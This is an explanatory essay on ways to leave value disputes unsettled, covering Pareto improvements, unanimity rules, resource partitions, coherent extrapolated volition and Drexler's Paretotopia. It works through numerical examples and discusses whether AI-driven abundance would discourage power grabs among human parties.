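# Pareto Improvements and Divided Resources as Ways to Leave Value Disputes Unsettled

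## The problem and the two designs

People disagree about what a good future is. Some of these disagreements are value disputes, which would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Philosophers, economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have looked for ways to live with value disputes without resolving them, and two designs recur in their work. One is to take only actions that every party prefers to some starting point. The other is to divide resources or territory so that each group can pursue its own values with its own share.

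One such dispute concerns wild animals. Conservationists have traditionally protected species, ecosystems and the processes that sustain them, including predation. A newer movement wants people to manage ecosystems so that individual animals suffer less. Sandler and Palmer (2025), in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering*, describe the two aims as largely opposed, because predation, hunger and competition drive natural processes and also cause much of the suffering. For now, the movement's advocates propose modest steps such as vaccination and fertility control. Some would eventually alter predators genetically so that they no longer hunt.

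Some of this dispute is factual. Critics doubt that most wild animals live as badly as the movement believes, and they expect that helping one population will often hurt another that competes with it or feeds on it. Better ecological research could answer both doubts. But Sandler and Palmer also report an objection about values. Many environmental ethicists hold that ecosystems have several kinds of value, while advocates of intervention tend to hold that only the welfare of individuals counts. Even if biologists showed that an intervention would work exactly as planned, the two camps would still disagree about whether to carry it out.

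### What it would take to settle the dispute

One side could win the dispute outright, a case that Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* illustrates with numbers. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists would eliminate most wild habitat if that ended the suffering there. The two sides race to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities, and the winner imposes its values on everything within reach. Tomasik assigns victory a utility of 100 and defeat a utility of 0, where utilities represent how strongly a party prefers one outcome to another. A party facing uncertain outcomes multiplies each utility by its probability and adds the results, so with even odds each side expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.

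If a vote replaced the race, the losers would still lose everything at issue. A simple count also ignores how much people care, so a majority with a faint liking for wilderness would outvote a minority that regards predation as a catastrophe.

Adding up preferences repairs that defect. Somebody assigns each party a utility function and a weight, then picks the action with the highest weighted total. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, identify this as a common assumption about how an AI system should serve many people at once. But the sum still settles the dispute, and it can do so as harshly as a vote. Let *x* be the fraction of land that stays wild. Suppose the ecologists have utility 100*x*, the welfarists have utility 100(1 − *x*), and the ecologists' weight is *w* out of a total of 1. The weighted total is then 100[*wx* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*)],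 which is largest at *x* = 1 for any *w* above one half, so a weight of 0.51 keeps every hectare wild. The choice of weights therefore decides the outcome, and people who disagree about nature have good reason to disagree about the weights too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also raise the more basic objection that a person's values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them all, in which case a utility function misdescribes even one person.

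AI developers already settle disputes in this way. To train a language model on human feedback, they ask people to judge its outputs, fit a reward model that predicts those judgments, and adjust the language model to score well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that when the judges really disagree about values, fitting one reward model amounts to aggregating their preferences. This sets the trade-offs between their values and hides how they were set.

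Some proposals avoid a single total. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align many AI systems with many sets of norms, each negotiated by the people it affects. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) presents a method for sorting people into groups that each agree on a value system, whereas earlier work looked for one consensus. Grouping people by their values does not by itself decide what happens to a valley when two groups want to treat it differently.

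### Why powerful AI makes the question pressing

Societies have long lived with deep value disputes, partly because nobody could act fully on their values. No one today can redesign a food web, for example. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how likely a very good future is, gives reasons to think that present agreement depends on such limits. People with different ideals agree on health, wealth and autonomy because these serve almost any aim. Once such goods are plentiful, people turn to what they value for its own sake, and there they differ. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences both want better medicine now. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second could regard as close to worthless.

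The essay also compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction leaves them far apart. On this view, people agree today because they have done so little reflecting. If the first people to control very capable AI also make decisions that later generations cannot undo, someone will have to decide how those systems handle value disputes that are still unsettled.

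### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known attempt to avoid making that choice by hand is Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV). Under this proposal, a superintelligent AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. In a clear sense Fred wants box B, and a helper who knows the facts can work that out. CEV extends the same reasoning from one missing fact to everything that people have not yet learned or thought through. Yudkowsky meant it as a starting procedure, which could replace itself if humanity's extrapolated wishes favoured that.

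CEV acts only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, whereas a weighted sum of preferences always returns a highest-scoring option, however bitterly people disagree. For Yudkowsky, coherence means strong agreement among many people without strong disagreement. It depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might not prevail against a strong and clear one held by 10%. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to steer the world towards one specific result. Where people's future choices are unpredictable, it should leave their options open, and if humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should "fail visibly and safely".

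Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains what the AI should do when people's extrapolated volitions agree on some things but not others. If people would coherently want not to be destroyed but would differ over pizza toppings, the AI should prevent their destruction and leave the toppings alone.

Pizza is an easy case because each person can eat a different one, but a forest is harder. If the AI leaves the forest alone, predation continues and the conservationists get what they wanted. Arbital offers some hope for animals, because a small group strongly opposed to cruelty should prevail over a majority that gains little from it. That reasoning doesn't apply when both sides care a great deal. Arbital does suggest a rule for acting without coherence, using the example of two people who must share one kind of juice. The rule is to look for a kind they both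 like or, failing that, one that one person likes and the other does not much mind, with a coin toss or the like to decide who wins.

Forethought expects a lot of disagreement to remain after extrapolation. Two people who both come to believe that the best future contains the most happiness could still disagree about what happiness is, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. If no moral truth exists apart from people's attitudes, nothing obliges them to choose alike. If one does exist, it may seem so alien that people who learn it decline to act on it. Nobody can run the extrapolation to test this argument, but anything short of full convergence would leave disputes for some other rule to handle.

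Yudkowsky considered one such rule, giving every individual their own wish. He thought it might make sense as a final arrangement but rejected it as a starting one. He argued that the programmers would have to decide how the individual domains interact, and that no collective process could later correct their mistakes. He also argued that humanity could move from a collective procedure to an individual one, but not back. The same worry applies to any plan that begins by dividing the world.

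### Two designs that leave the dispute open

A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, by each party's own judgement. For example, wardens on an island might protect nesting birds by poisoning rats with an anticoagulant that kills slowly. If quick-killing traps work as well and cost the same, switching to them pleases the welfarists and leaves the conservationists no worse off. Both groups can approve the switch without agreeing on whether wild nature has value of its own. Whether a change counts as a Pareto improvement can depend on the baseline, which here is the poisoning campaign already under way.

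A resource partition divides resources or territory so that each holder can use its share according to its own values. For example, if conservationists and welfarists both have a claim to two similar valleys, each group could take one. The conservationists would leave their valley alone, while the welfarists would vaccinate, feed and give contraceptives to the animals in theirs. Neither group would have to endorse what the other does.

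Whether one valley is worth having depends on how fast value to the holder rises with the amount held. Under diminishing returns, each additional unit of resources is worth less to its holder than the last, while under linear returns every unit is worth the same. Suppose a group values both valleys together at 100 and neither at 0. An even chance of getting both or neither is then worth 50, and the group compares this with getting one valley for certain.

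- If its utility follows the square root of its share, one valley is worth 100 × √0.5, or about 71, and it prefers the partition.
- If its returns are linear, one valley is worth 50, and it has no preference between the partition and the gamble.
- If its utility follows the square of its share, one valley is worth 25, and it prefers to gamble.

Tomasik thinks parties of the last sort are rare but warns against ruling them out. He also notes that when two parties have linear returns and completely exclusive values, splitting resources in proportion to their chances of winning leaves neither better off, on average, than fighting. In practice, fighting also destroys things, and parties often value different resources, so a deal may still benefit both.

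Whether people's returns to resources diminish, and how quickly, is therefore a central question. Forethought expects that returns usually diminish quickly for what people want for themselves, and slowly or not at all for what they want for the world at large. There are exceptions, such as a person who collects galaxies for the pleasure of owning them. A reader commenting on the Arbital page argues that growth in total resources may end the conflict among people who want happy, normal lives, but that preferences about the world as a whole remain in tension because satisfying any of them takes resources.

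The designs can be combined, because one party may offer a partition as a Pareto improvement. With square-root utilities, each group gets a utility of 71 if they take one valley each, compared with an expected utility of 50 from a fight at even odds. Compromise can also work within a single territory. In Tomasik's example, the welfarists remove 60% of the suffering wild animals but choose those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that large animals do not depend on, and keep some of everything. He supposes that each side values this bargain at 60. In a much larger case that Forethought describes, most people might want a future close to common-sense ideas of a good life, while a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. They could trade so that the majority gets the Milky Way and the minority gets all the other reachable galaxies, which would bring both groups close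 to the best future they can imagine.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a framework in which people form communities of their own choosing and may leave them. In 2014, the blogger Scott Alexander described Archipelago, a design of many self-governing communities under a minimal common government. In 2018, the engineer Eric Drexler used the name Paretotopia for reachable futures that nearly all parties today would strongly prefer. The proposals of 2025 and 2026 extend division to space. Forethought's version divides galaxies. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of such proposals, describes another, Stratified Utopia, as nested shells around Earth, with familiar human life on the inside and more exotic aims further out.

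### Three tests

Each proposal in this tradition faces the same three questions: is it stable, is it fair, and is it enough?

An arrangement is stable if the parties keep to it when their power or their wishes change. Tomasik points out that with more than two parties, a bargain can leave every party better off than fighting would and still collapse, because some of them would do even better by leaving together. A right to leave a community also needs protection, and according to the survey, this requires a body that can overrule everyone and whose authority nobody can escape.

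Fairness concerns how much each party gets and whether they have good reason to accept it. Tomasik holds that bargains inevitably give more to the powerful, since a party that would probably win a fight will not settle for little. An outcome can therefore be better than conflict for everyone and still favor whoever started with the most power.

An arrangement is enough if the holders of each set of values get most of what they want, even when resources are scarce, returns are linear, or groups affect one another. The two valleys may fail this test, because the welfarists wanted to end wild animals' suffering and foxes still hunt in the conservationists' valley.

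## Acting only on what nobody opposes

The wardens' switch to quick-killing traps was a Pareto improvement. To make only changes of that kind, a decision-maker can list the parties, fix a baseline, ask each party to compare every option with that baseline, and reject any option that makes someone worse off. Economists fell back on this Pareto test after Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that nobody can compare one person's happiness with another's. Econlib's *The Poverty of Social Choice* explains that the test survived his critique because it only requires comparing how the same person would fare under different options.

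Suppose A and B have three options, and each pair of numbers gives A's payoff and then B's.

| Option | Payoffs (A, B) | From baseline (5, 5) | From baseline (9, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (8, 6) | passes | fails, A loses 1 |
| Y | (6, 9) | passes | fails, A loses 3 |
| Z | (12, 4) | fails, B loses 1 | passes |

From (5, 5), both X and Y pass the test. A prefers X and B prefers Y, and the test provides no way to choose between them. Y has the higher total, 15 against 14, but adding the payoffs means comparing A's gains with B's, which Robbins ruled out.

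The same problem arises when an AI system keeps several objectives separate. The system can list the Pareto frontier, meaning the options where doing better on one objective would require doing worse on another, but it still has to choose one of them. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) sees three ways to choose: weigh the objectives after all, break the tie arbitrarily, or ask a human every time, which becomes impractical when there are many decisions.

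The wording of the test also matters when people cannot rank their own options. Suppose Ann and Ben each regard a job in law and a job in music as neither better nor worse than the other, and a small pay rise does not tip the balance. Ann starts in law at basic pay and Ben in law at the higher rate. They then go through four changes:

- Ann gets the rise in law, and Ben moves to music at basic pay.
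- Ben gets the rise in music, and Ann moves to music at basic pay.
- Ann gets the rise in music, and Ben moves to law at basic pay.
- Ben gets the rise in law, and Ann moves to law at basic pay.

Two parties can go through four changes, each making one of them better off and leaving the other "not worse off", and end up where they began. Hedden's *Parity and Pareto* rejects the "not worse" wording because it leads to such cycles. A safer rule requires every party to find the change at least as good as the baseline. This rule blocks more options, since a party who cannot compare a change with the baseline cannot approve it.

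### Choosing the baseline

If A and B start at (9, 3) instead, only Z passes, although Z was the one option that failed from (5, 5). The payoffs don't show whether A got 9 by working hard or by taking B's land last year. Somebody has to decide which starting point counts, and that requires a judgement about who is entitled to what, which the test was meant to avoid.

The conservationists and welfarists could disagree about which baseline to use for their two valleys. Suppose both valleys are wild today. Giving one to the welfarists is not a Pareto improvement on the present, because the conservationists lose by it. But if the baseline is an equal division, the welfarists lose when both valleys stay wild. The parties could also use the no-deal outcome as the baseline, but then each can gain by threatening to make that outcome worse for the other.

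The baseline may also change while the parties deliberate. Suppose A and B are at (5, 5) today, and a spreading disease will take them to (3, 5) if nobody acts. A treatment that leads to (4, 6) is a Pareto improvement over what would otherwise happen, but not over today, because A ends up worse off. Doing nothing fails the comparison with today for the same reason.

The economist James Buchanan built a theory of constitutions on unanimous agreement, and critics charged him with favoring the status quo. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, take the charge seriously. They give an example in which five voters decide by a two-thirds rule, so the present arrangement stays whether three of them want to keep it or three want to replace it. A unanimity rule favors the status quo even more. Munger and Vanberg reply that critics need their own standard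 for judging which arrangements are legitimate, and Buchanan doubted that anyone could supply one that did not rest on agreement. This is a fair challenge to the critics, but it does not show that the present arrangement is legitimate.

### Unanimity as a voting rule

The obvious way to find out whether anyone objects to a change is to ask everyone and give each person a veto. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed this for public spending in 1896. As Thomas recounts in *Knut Wicksell* (2023), he wanted parliaments to vote on each project together with the taxes that would pay for it. If a project is worth more than it costs, some division of the cost will leave everyone better off. Wicksell held that a project is not worth its cost if no division can win unanimous support.

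Suppose a lighthouse would cost 90 and be worth 60, 40 and 20 to three villages, for a total of 120. If they split the cost equally, each village pays 30, so the third village votes no. If they pay 45, 30 and 15 instead, they gain 15, 10 and 5, and all three can vote yes. If the lighthouse were worth only 80 to them in total, no split of the cost could satisfy everyone.

Wicksell wanted to protect people from majorities that spend other people's money. He expected the state to take on more work under his rule, because people would stop opposing useful projects once they no longer feared paying more than the projects were worth to them. He also held that taxation can be just only if property and income are justly distributed, so he did not treat existing wealth as a neutral baseline. Thomas notes that Wicksell favoured confiscatory inheritance taxes to equalise people's opportunities.

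Buchanan later described the unanimity rule as "the Wicksellian equivalent of a Pareto move", a line that Brennan and Lomasky quote. He and Gordon Tullock made the case for it in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, they consider several owners drilling into one pool of oil. Each owner's drilling reduces what the others can extract, so all of them may want a collective limit. But if a majority sets the quotas, an owner with more modern equipment may have to accept a limit that suits everyone else. Any rule short of unanimity leaves each owner at risk of being outvoted.

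Requiring unanimity makes agreement harder to reach, however. Buchanan and Tullock explain in their next chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, that when a deal creates a surplus, each party has reason to hide how much it wants the deal and to hold out for a larger share. In the lighthouse case the surplus is 30, and any village can destroy all of it by refusing. The third village could hold out until the other two pay the full 90 and give it another 10. It would then gain 30 and they would gain nothing. Either of the others could try the same, and with more parties the bargaining takes longer.

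A rule slightly weaker than unanimity removes much of this power. Buchanan and Tullock point to towns where the owners of 20% of the nearby property can block an exception to the zoning rules. A lone owner who demands a large payment there risks getting nothing, because he may not find enough neighbours to block the exception with him. Wicksell also accepted approximate unanimity, and Wagner's *Knut Wicksell and Contemporary Political Economy* cites three-quarters and seven-eighths as the majorities Wicksell used as examples. Wagner compares choosing the required majority to setting the threshold for a statistical test, since a stricter rule stops more bad projects but also more good ones.

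Buchanan and Tullock argue that people who don't yet know which side of future votes they will be on can unanimously agree to be bound by votes that are not unanimous. Each person weighs the harm they might suffer if outvoted against the time and money saved on bargaining. But this works least well for communities with deep differences over values. Bargaining takes more time and money there, since people know less about what others will accept, and being outvoted is more dangerous. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that such communities should decide fewer things collectively.

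### Does any change hurt nobody?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, in *The Pointlessness of Pareto* (1991), argues that the Pareto test almost never identifies a change worth making. If people knew of a change that would hurt nobody and could make it, they would already have done so. Anyone who objects to a change believes, rightly or wrongly, that it will leave them worse off. So before anyone acts, no available change passes the test.

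Calabresi counts losses broadly. In his sense, people can be worse off because they think the winners don't deserve their gains, because they envy the winners, or because they give up a bargaining chip by consenting. Counting only money would allow many more changes, but it would mean deciding that the other losses don't matter, which not everyone will accept. Those losses are often the ones at stake in a value dispute. But counting them gives people a veto over how others live, which leads to the conflict between personal freedom and the Pareto principle that the economist Amartya Sen called the liberal paradox.

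Calabresi agrees that ignorance and the cost of negotiating keep people from many harmless improvements, but he treats these obstacles like friction in an engine. They limit what people can do now, and someone has to invent a way to reduce them. This concession leaves more room for the test than his title suggests. Nobody could switch to quick-killing traps before someone designed them, and a society that invents quickly will keep finding new changes to test. New inventions can also create losers. When the wardens buy traps, the firm that sold them poison loses a customer.

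Because so few changes pass, economists often use a weaker test named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they pay. Suppose the payoffs to A and B are sums of money. Moving from (5, 5) to Z gives A another 7 and costs B 1. If A then pays B 2, they end up at (10, 6), and both are better off than at the start. Z passes the test even if A pays nothing, which leaves B with 4.

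Calabresi quotes Kaldor's defence that judging such a policy involves no comparison between people, because it could be carried out with everyone's consent. But as long as nobody compensates B, calling Z an improvement means deciding that A's gain matters more than B's loss. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued that people would have agreed in advance to live by the Kaldor-Hicks rule. Calabresi answers that they made no such agreement and might well have chosen other terms. He also notes the Scitovsky paradox, in which moving from one state to another passes the Kaldor-Hicks test and so does moving back.

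Buchanan insisted that the winners actually pay the losers. According to Munger and Vanberg, one of his reasons was that an outside expert can only guess what would satisfy someone, and the guess is untested until that person accepts an offer. In value disputes there may be no acceptable offer. A conservationist who thinks it wrong to re-engineer a species may refuse any sum, and then the winners could not compensate the losers even in principle.

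Drexler's Paretotopia relaxes the test differently. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he asks only that "(almost) everyone is better off, and (almost) no one is worse off" than in the current state. The "almost" prevents a lone hold-out from blocking a change, much as Wicksell's seven-eighths did. It also allows some people to end up worse off, with no stated limit on how many or by how much. One per cent of eight billion people is 80 million, and if they all hold the same minority values, the dispute over values returns. Drexler expects few people to have reason to object once resources increase vastly, so his case depends mainly on that growth.

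### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes a poor country that can have a free bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. One group considers the country's traditional way of life backward and expects foreign goods and people to arrive in large numbers and end it. The other group treasures that way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Both groups want the bridge. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and holds that it gives an outside body no reason to build, because the groups disagree both about what will happen and about what would be good.

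His algebra also applies to wagers. Suppose conservationists and welfarists agree that a valley will stay wild if next summer is wet and be managed if it is dry. Each side values getting its way at 10 and losing at 0. The conservationists think a wet summer is 80% likely, while the welfarists think a dry one is 80% likely. Each side therefore expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 from the plan and prefers it to a coin toss, which is worth 5. If they agreed that the chance of a wet summer was *p*, the plan would be worth 10*p* to the conservationists and 10(1 − *p*) to the welfarists. These values add up to 10, so they could not both be above 5. Both sides prefer the plan to a coin toss only because they disagree about the weather.

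Mongin shows that under the standard theory of rational choice, spurious agreement arises whenever two people assign different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, provided they have a rich enough range of gambles. *Philippe Mongin*, a memorial article on his work, gives the example of war, where two sides may both agree to fight because each is confident of winning.

One can reply that adults have a right to make bets, which is persuasive when both sides have seen the same evidence and risk only what is theirs. This is much less persuasive when whoever proposes the bet knows more than the parties. An adviser who favoured the conservationists and knew the summer would be wet could suggest the plan above and get the welfarists' free consent to losing the valley.

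Agreement about the facts can also mislead. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains only a few white ones, then put it back without showing the other. An observer asks each whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew white answers "odd", assuming that the other person probably did not. If both answer "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is two and the right answer is "even". The two change their minds once they hear each other's answers. Anyone who collects approvals separately should therefore let the parties compare their evidence before treating their agreement as consent.

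### Who holds a veto

Whoever lists the parties decides whose objections count. Munger and Vanberg note that Buchanan's model of politics as exchange has no outsiders, because the agreement includes everyone in the relevant situation. Drexler asks what "a wide range of actors today" would prefer. Under either approach, people not yet born, animals and digital minds (computer systems that may have experiences of their own) usually have no veto. For example, if two towns build a cheap dam that serves them well for sixty years and then collapses, everyone on the list gains, but people born later who are harmed by the collapse had no chance to object.

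Someone on the list can object on behalf of those left out. By Calabresi's broad definition, a welfarist who thinks a policy makes foxes suffer is worse off under it and can veto it. The foxes then depend on having a human advocate, who may misjudge what is good for them or trade the veto for something else.

Giving trustees their own vetoes would create further problems. A large policy changes who meets whom and therefore which people are born, so a trustee for future generations often cannot point to anyone it makes worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Anyone who can copy digital minds could multiply the vetoes on one side or build minds that consent to anything. Each additional trustee could also become a hold-out.

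### The test as a filter

Defenders of the Pareto test can accept much of this criticism if they use the test only to remove options and leave the final choice to some other method. From (5, 5), the test removes Z, and A and B could then toss a coin between X and Y. Either result leaves both better off than before, so the test's incompleteness does them little harm.

Z has the highest total, 16, so a planner who added the payoffs would choose it and leave B with less than before. The filter prevents this without requiring anyone to decide whose values are correct or to compare A's happiness with B's. That was Wicksell's aim when he gave minorities a veto over taxes. The filter also limits the damage from mistakes, because a planner with a false theory of what is good for B still needs B's consent. Even Calabresi grants that changes which hurt nobody, if any were available, would undeniably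 be worth making.

This protection is only as good as the baseline. If A reached (9, 3) by taking B's land, X and Y would each return something to B, but the filter removes both. B can recover the land only if A agrees to give it up.

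## How a much larger total changes the incentives

When the total is fixed, one party can gain only what the other loses, so no new division is a Pareto improvement. When the total grows, some new divisions are. In the 2018 talk that introduced Paretotopia, Drexler imagined two parties dividing one unit of resources and asked how their interests change as the total grows. He expected the growth to come from AI systems that automate research and then production, until people could use energy and materials from across the solar system.

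Suppose two parties each start with 0.5. If the total grows by 50%, to 1.5, an equal split gives each party 0.75. But if one party takes 90%, it gets 1.35 and leaves the other with 0.15, less than a third of its starting amount. If the total grows a thousandfold, a party that takes 90% still leaves the other with 100, which is 200 times its starting amount. A 10% share is worth exactly 0.5 when the total has grown fivefold, so beyond that point even a 90/10 split leaves both parties with more than they started with. In Drexler's illustration, billionaires remain the richest and build starships, while the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft.

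Drexler's 2024 article, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, puts typical growth of the world economy at about 3.5% a year. At that rate, a 50% increase takes 12 years and a thousandfold increase takes 200 years, so negotiators have had no reason to plan for a thousandfold increase. Drexler thinks AI could make one possible within the period that decision-makers plan for.

### What a grab is worth

A party that could have 500 might still try for 900. Drexler argues against trying by assuming that utility is the logarithm of holdings, so each doubling is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is then worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

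Measured in natural logarithms (ln), a party's gain from moving from 0.5 to *x* is ln(*x*/0.5). After thousandfold growth, an equal share, 500, is a gain of ln 1000 = 6.91, and a 90% share, 900, is a gain of ln 1800 = 7.50. Grabbing the larger share adds only 0.59, and it provokes resistance. Suppose a failed grab starts a conflict that prevents the expansion, leaving the grabber at 0.5 with no gain. If the chance of failure is *q*, the expected gain from the attempt is 7.50 × (1 − *q*), which exceeds the safe 6.91 only when *q* is below about 8%.

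The same calculation gives the highest risk of failure at which trying to grab 90% is still worthwhile, for other amounts of growth and for parties with linear utility.

| Total grows by a factor of | Logarithmic utility | Linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 59% | 71% |
| 10 | 20% | 47% |
| 100 | 11% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 44% |
| 1,000,000 | 4% | 44% |

As the total grows, a party with logarithmic utility becomes steadily more cautious. Growth has little effect on a party with linear utility, which compares 900 with 500 and will accept a 44% risk of failure however large the total becomes.

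The thresholds fall if conflict leaves the grabber with less than it started with. For example, if failure destroys nine-tenths of its present holdings, the 8% threshold falls to 6%. The logarithm is a poor guide to how people treat extreme losses, however. It approaches minus infinity as holdings approach zero, so the formula rules out any gamble with some chance of losing everything, even today, yet governments with nuclear weapons run some risk of that kind.

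The thresholds also depend on what the parties believe about their chances. A leader who is 95% sure of success would still grab. Drexler's January 2026 synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, argues that nobody can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race, because rivals may have secret capabilities, algorithms may advance at an unexpected pace, and no one knows how a conflict between AI systems would go. He expects these uncertainties to last until it is too late to change course. If he is right, a grab carries far more than an 8% risk of failure, though an overconfident leader may still attempt one.

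### Judging from today's position

Under logarithmic utility, the difference between a 90% share and a 50% share is ln 1.8, or about 0.59, whatever the total. A party therefore gains as much utility from getting 900 instead of 500 as from getting 0.9 instead of 0.5. A larger total discourages a party from trying to grab the larger share only because a failed attempt would forfeit more. The attempt puts a utility gain of 0.41 at risk if the total is set to grow by 50%, and 6.91 if it is set to grow a thousandfold.

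The argument therefore works only if conflict endangers the growth. Suppose the expansion happens whatever the parties do, and a party whose grab fails still gets 10% of the new total. The size of the total then cancels out, and grabbing is worthwhile whenever the risk of failure is below 27%. Once the wealth has arrived, parties have as much reason to fight over it as over the same proportions of today's resources.

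In a footnote to the 2024 article, Drexler answers that decision-makers face a single step and judge it from their current position. He imagines someone with $100,000 a year for personal consumption. This person might double that income, or might be certain of a windfall and have to choose between $100 million and $200 million a year. Both doublings have the same value on a logarithmic scale, but Drexler expects that most people would care far more about the first. If so, 0.59 overstates how much a party values the larger share of a distant fortune, and the true threshold is below 8%. He gives no data for this expectation, which seems plausible for personal consumption but less so for someone who wants to use the money to change the world.

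The reply also depends on the growth coming from one large decision. Seventeen rounds of 50% growth multiply a total by almost 1,000. If the parties could attempt a grab in every round, and would lose only that round's growth if they failed, the 59% threshold in the table would apply to each round. Drexler accepts this condition, and his 2026 synthesis limits the result to "a single, large move (not a series of small steps)".

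Even after a single step, a party that agreed to an equal split when it held 0.5 will hold 500 and judge further gains against that amount. The agreement therefore has to remain binding after the party's original reason for accepting it is gone.

### Windfalls and violence

Colombia's civil war offers some evidence on whether greater wealth reduces fighting. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, studied violence in 978 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. When the price of coffee or oil changed, they compared how violence changed in places that produced a lot of it and places that produced little or none. Colombia exported too little oil to affect the world price, but enough coffee that the war itself might have moved the coffee price. For coffee, they therefore used only the price movements they could trace to exports from Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia. They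 also used rainfall and temperature to predict where farmers would grow coffee, in case earlier violence had influenced planting.

Between 1997 and 2003 the coffee price roughly halved. This led to 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks, 22% more clashes and 14% more casualties in the average coffee-growing municipality, compared with places that grew none. Wages and working hours also fell more in coffee areas. Armed groups recruited in the countryside, and several paid their fighters, so people who earned less from farming gave up less income by joining.

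Oil had the opposite effect. Its price roughly quadrupled between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks in the average oil-producing municipality rose by about 14% relative to places without oil. Dube and Vargas found no clear effect on guerrilla attacks. Higher oil prices didn't change local wages, but they raised municipal revenue, which gave armed groups more to steal, and paramilitaries kidnapped more politicians and community leaders.

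The pattern extends beyond Colombia. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, combined 46 natural experiments on commodity prices and civil conflict. On average, price changes had no effect on the likelihood of conflict. But conflict became less likely when prices rose for labour-intensive crops, and more likely when they rose for oil or for minerals that small-scale miners dig and fighters can easily loot.

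The coffee result supports Drexler's reasoning, since people with more to lose by fighting did less of it. The oil result fits the case in which the wealth arrives whatever the parties do, because wells kept producing while armed groups competed for the proceeds. Wealth from AI may be more like oil, because automated production needs few workers and most of the income could go to whoever controls the machines. The comparison is loose, though. Oil prices rose fourfold rather than a thousandfold, and a farm worker considering joining a militia faces a different choice from a government that risks a world war.

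### The scramble before abundance arrives

If shares of the future depend on who is ahead when the expansion begins, the prospect of abundance gives parties a reason to fight over position now. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls this a possible "last scramble" and suggests that it could be the most dangerous phase, because AI capabilities would be advancing before the means of cooperation were ready. A party with linear utility would give up almost everything it owns today to move from 50% to 51%, because one percentage point of the enlarged total is worth 10, or twenty times its present resources.

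Mistrust can draw parties with logarithmic utility into the same race. Suppose the expansion has a 10% chance of failing if one party races for control and a 20% chance if both do, and that failure leaves both with 0.5. If the expansion succeeds, a lone racer gets 90% of it, while two racers each have even odds of getting 90% or 10%. A's expected gains are as follows.

| | B holds back | B races |
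|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6.91 | 4.77 |
| A races | 6.75 | 5.12 |

A does best by doing what it expects B to do, whether that is holding back or racing. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it is at least 68% sure that B will, and B faces the same choice. The two may therefore race even though both have logarithmic utility, could gain a thousandfold, and prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

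Drexler's main answer in the 2018 talk was that analysts and officials should prepare by drafting agreements through unofficial diplomacy before governments take the prospect of abundance seriously. Then, when events discredit the old policies, each institution would know that the others also see a better option, which could raise A's confidence in B above 68%. The 2026 synthesis adds that abundance changes what parties want without making them safe from one another, so Drexler's plans also include strong defences and ways to verify what rivals are doing.

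Preparation works only if the parties believe the expansion is coming. Drexler complained in 2018 that the technologies officials found credible and the ones he considered realistic did not overlap at all. It may be worse if only some parties believe than if none do, because a government that expects a thousandfold expansion can buy land, mineral rights or computing power cheaply from parties that don't.

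### Wants that growth does not satisfy

In some respects the logarithm understates how much abundance can calm people. Drexler notes that people can satisfy some desires completely, after which more resources add nothing. He also expects information to make up a growing share of what people value, and one person can use a design or a piece of music without leaving less for anyone else.

But becoming richer can also change which wants people spend on. Forethought argues that people with vast resources will spend most of them on whatever has the most slowly diminishing returns, since they will already have met their other wants. Suppose someone values personal consumption *c* at ln *c* and spending *w* on a favourite cause at 0.01*w*. This person will spend the first 100 units on consumption and any further units on the cause, because beyond 100 an additional unit of consumption is worth less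 than 0.01.

If the total grows a hundredfold, neither an equal share of 50 nor a 90% share of 90 reaches that point, so the person behaves exactly like someone with logarithmic utility and will grab only if the risk of failure is below 11%. With thousandfold growth, an equal share leaves 400 for the cause and a 90% share leaves 800. The threshold rises to 30%, so the additional growth makes grabbing more attractive. Nobody could predict this from the person's behaviour today, when they hold 0.5 and spend all of it on themselves.

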